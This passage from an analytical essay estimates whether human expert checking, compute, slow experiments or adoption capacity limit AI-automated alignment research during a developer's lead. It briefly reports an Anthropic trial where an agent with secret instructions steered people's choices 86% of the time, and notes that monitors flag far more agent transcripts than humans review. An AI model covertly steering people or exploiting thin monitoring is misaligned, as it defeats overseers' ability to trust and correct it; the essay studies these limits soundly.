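Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic itself rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company found no area in which Claude works without people.

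Anthropic's figures don't include a count of agents doing alignment research. About 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development went to safety in a sample week in July. If the same share of agents worked on safety, there would be 3,600 of them. If each finished a paper every six days, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, they would produce about 109,000 candidates in 26 weeks, or 42 for every 20-hour check.

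That estimate is far too high, because many of the agents must be doing routine engineering. But just 86 agents working at that pace, 0.3% of those on Anthropic's platform, would fill all of the 100 experts' time. So the estimate could be ten or even forty times too high, and the agents would still produce more than the experts could check.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If researchers spent half of an eight-hour day on checking, they would have about 42 minutes for each workday of agent effort. That might be plenty of time to check a routine code change but far too little for a new experiment.

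Agents also already seem to be waiting for people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for human input. If each session has to wait for its answer before going on, doubling Claude's speed would cut the total time by only 10%, while instant answers would cut it by 80%. But the 80% includes waiting for instructions or permission, and perhaps nights and lunch breaks. A researcher with ten sessions open may also lose nothing when nine of them are idle. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports more specifically that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. That is good evidence about engineering but weaker evidence about alignment research, where something other than review can be the bottleneck.

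### Computing power

AI researchers named computing power as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two participants said that the bottleneck in finding ideas is validation, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a thought experiment from an interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which a company that employed all the world's most brilliant people but had a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than it does now.

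These views are mostly about making AI more capable. Redwood Research's guess in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is too: that making researchers' labour five times faster would roughly double the pace of AI progress. If so, Amdahl's law implies that even infinitely fast labour would make progress only 2.7 times faster. Redwood Research is disputing an Anthropic estimate, which it reads as implying that labour would have to be about 40 times faster to double the pace. If Anthropic is right, faster labour helps even less.

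Unlimited computing power would have a ceiling too. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. However much computing the AI gets, research can speed up by at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ approaches zero, this becomes Amdahl's limit. The PhD students surveyed for *Barbarians at the Gate* spent about 20% of their research time on evaluation. If that were the only part left for people, α would be 0.8 and Amdahl's limit would be 5. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the limit would be about 8.5. Both figures leave out the extra checking that the AI's own output requires, so the real limit is probably lower.

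Alignment projects vary widely in how much computing they need. Each method in Anthropic's August study trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* quotes Anthropic's interpretability researchers as writing that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model did. That model is now several generations old, but finding all of a model's features probably still takes a lot of computing.

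A developer can at least move computing power to safety research from other work. In the July sample week, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, so doubling that would take only about 6% of the computing away from everything else. Raj also cites Anthropic's caution that computing is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing. During a lead, a developer willing to make this shift should find it easier to add computing power than expert time.

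### Experiments that take days or weeks

Some research is slow no matter how many people and chips are available. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to design data storage software. Testing one candidate under different conditions took roughly four hours, so the search ran for weeks. They doubt that stronger models will fix this. A better model may need fewer attempts, but the software still has to warm up and run steadily before anyone can measure its performance.

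Their remedy is a "pre-critic", an AI system that reads a candidate design's code and skips the full test if the design looks unpromising. Nobody yet knows whether language models can judge this well. If the pre-critic rejects a good design, nobody runs the full test on it, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

These results are preliminary and come from another field, but they are a useful comparison with checking. An expert with 20 hours a week for checking needs a week to finish a 20-hour check. The table shows how many successive rounds fit in 26 weeks if an expert checks each result before the next experiment starts.

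| Length of experiment | Rounds with a one-week check | Rounds with a half-week check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 25 | 50 |
| 3 weeks | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Halving the checking time doubles the number of rounds when experiments are short, but hardly matters when they take three weeks. In that case, the developer would gain more by running several experiments at once or finding a smaller one that answers the same question.

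Letting the agents run many rounds between human checks avoids most of the delay, but Zheng and colleagues' project shows the risk. They gave an agent $50 to build a fast storage system, and the one it built lost some user updates because the written instructions didn't rule this out. In another experiment, a design passed its tests, and only a manual inspection revealed that simultaneous operations could interfere. With four-hour tests and a $50 budget, the loss is small, but a team whose alignment project went wrong unchecked for two months of a six-month lead would lose a third of its time.

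### Choosing the work and using the results

David Africa, who reviewed the agent's persona paper, thinks the main bottleneck comes before any experiment starts. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but people still have to turn vague worries about alignment into precise questions and decide which directions matter. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, and that senior researchers with good judgement would become more valuable as a result.

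*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) starts from a similar premise for science in general. It argues that if reasoning becomes abundant, selection, validation, physical evidence, trust and institutional authority become harder constraints. Alignment researchers need less physical evidence than most scientists, because most of their experiments run on computers, but the other constraints apply to them just as much.

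Choosing also takes experts' time away from checking. Suppose each of the 100 experts moves eight of their 20 weekly hours from checking to choosing. In six months they could then complete 1,560 checks of 20 hours each, down from 2,600. To get the same 650 good results, they would have to raise the yield from 25% to about 42%. Better choices could plausibly do that, because the yield counts only results worth having, which excludes sound answers to pointless questions.

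Even good results help only if the developer can use them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes the strongest version of this argument. It argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that AI capability limits alignment research, which will therefore speed up as the risks grow.

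For example, the experts' 650 sound results amount to 25 a week. If the team that trains the production model can safely test and adopt one change every two weeks, it will adopt 13 in six months. Checking faster would then only lengthen the list of unused good ideas. The mismatch would be smaller in practice, because many of the 650 would feed into other research rather than require a change to the production model. But the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 in April suggests that adoption takes more than passing a good method to another team.

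The paper's argument overlaps a good deal with the argument about checking. A company that hasn't trained reviewers, or hasn't decided who can approve a result, lacks institutional capacity, and its staff would see this as a shortage of checking. More capable AI wouldn't fix either problem by itself. But even a perfectly organised company would still have some of the checking problem, because people can't yet judge certain claims.

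### Where checking runs out first

The answer therefore differs by type of work. The table shows what would most likely limit each type first, assuming that agents are plentiful and the developer is willing to give them computing power. These are judgements, and no study has compared the limits directly.

| Kind of alignment work | Probable first limit |
|---|---|
| Improving a method against a fixed score | The quality of the test, then machine time |
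| Proving a precisely stated theorem in Lean | Choosing a theorem that applies to real models |
| Short experiments without a fixed test | Expert time for checking |
| Experiments that need long training runs | Calendar time |
| Changing how the production model is trained | The developer's ability to test and adopt changes |
| Claims about a model's hidden goals | Expert time, then the lack of a reliable search method |
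| Conceptual arguments and overall safety assessments | Expert time, then the limits of expert judgement |

Checking most clearly limits the pace of work on short experiments without a fixed test. An agent can run one in hours, but an expert may need days to decide what it shows. More expert time would directly increase the number of results others can use.

More expert time would also help with an overall safety assessment, but it wouldn't remove the blind spots and shared assumptions that worry Bowkis and colleagues. These problems matter most at the end of the lead, when somebody has to use the assessment to decide whether to release the next model.

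### What a developer could do beforehand

Training people to check research takes experts' time, which is much better spent before the lead starts than during it. Suppose a trainee needs 100 hours of an expert's help and can then check at half an expert's speed. Working 20 hours a week, a trainee who is ready on the first day of a 26-week lead does as much checking as an expert would in 260 hours. If training takes up the first 13 weeks, that falls to 130 hours, and subtracting the 100 hours the expert spent on training leaves a net gain of only 30.

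There should be no shortage of candidates. About 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number who worked full-time on technical safety the year before. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But most of the graduates will be new to research and will need the hands-on experience that Catalini and colleagues emphasise, so a developer would have to let them run some experiments that agents could finish sooner.

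Building tests in advance has a similar advantage. A test that takes 500 expert hours to build uses about 1% of the experts' checking time if they build it during the lead, and none if they built it earlier. But part of the work will have to wait for the newest model, because each generation of models needs new tests.

Agreeing on standards of evidence takes fewer resources than either. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) distinguishes papers that have been reproduced from those that have only been reviewed, and argues for several levels of certification instead of a single pass mark. For alignment research, the lowest level could require an AI system to rerun the code and get the same numbers. A higher level could require an expert to test the claim on a different model, and the highest could require two teams to reach the conclusion by different methods. The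 developer would decide in advance which level each kind of decision needs.

Machines can probably do most of the work at the lowest level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But rerunning the code would not have exposed the faults in the persona paper, so a low-level certificate would have to state clearly that nobody has judged the conclusion.

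Certificates also need checking. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* reports that when researchers tested the articles with open-data badges in one journal issue, only one in fourteen fully reproduced. A developer with impressive standards but no audits could end up more confident than one with no standards.

A developer could also change how agents report their work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) proposes "blueprints" that record how a paper's claims depend on its evidence, so that authors do more of the work of verification. It acknowledges that if blueprints shift only part of that work, authors may do more without saving reviewers much effort. This is a smaller worry inside a laboratory than at a journal, because agents would do the extra work and cost little to run. The expert would still have to confirm that the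 evidence supports the claim.

Other industries also need to check what AI produces, so it would be easier to let them solve these problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this as some comfort, but warns that automation across science and engineering could come only after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

### What it could do during the lead

Once the lead has started, the most useful step is probably to check only the results that an important decision depends on. If there are 50 of these, and two experts independently spend 80 hours each on every result, checking takes 8,000 hours, which is 15% of what the 100 experts can supply. A team of 20 with the right specialties could do it in the six months, with 2,400 hours left over.

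The drawback is that people have to pick the right 50, and with thousands of candidates they would need AI systems to help. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. An agent that judges importance poorly could influence the list in the same way without secret instructions. The experts could reduce this risk a little if, before seeing any results, they wrote down which questions the decision depends on.

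Anthropic already relies on this kind of filtering to monitor its agents' behaviour. Its system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000. That may be sensible for finding serious misconduct, but in research a safety argument can depend on a result that the filter ranks as low priority.

The developer could also spend less time on each check and accept less certainty. In the earlier illustration, shortening the check from 20 hours to 5 raises the share of unsound results that pass from 20% to 67%. Both checks pass 95% of sound results, and the yield is 25%.

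| Length of check | Checks in six months | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2,600 | About 620 | 390 |
| 5 hours | 10,400 | About 2,500 | About 5,200 |

With the shorter check, the team accepts four times as many sound results and 13 times as many unsound ones. That could be worthwhile when the next experiment will quickly expose a mistake, as in a search for promising training methods. It would be reckless for a claim that a model is safe to release, because the mistake might not be discovered until the model has caused harm.

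Finally, the developer could try to extend the lead by delaying its own next model or by agreeing with competitors to slow down together. Each extra month gives the 100 experts about 8,700 more hours, enough for 433 checks of 20 hours each. It also allows time for long experiments to finish and for the training team to adopt what works, which hiring more checkers would not do.

A delay works only if competitors don't use the time to catch up. A developer that waits alone uses up its lead, and gains nothing once the next company releases an equally capable model that was checked less carefully. An agreement avoids this, but it takes time to negotiate, and each side must be able to tell whether the other is complying. Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself"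 once models help to build their successors. A company that believes this will expect a month's delay to do the most commercial harm at the stage when its experts have the most to check.
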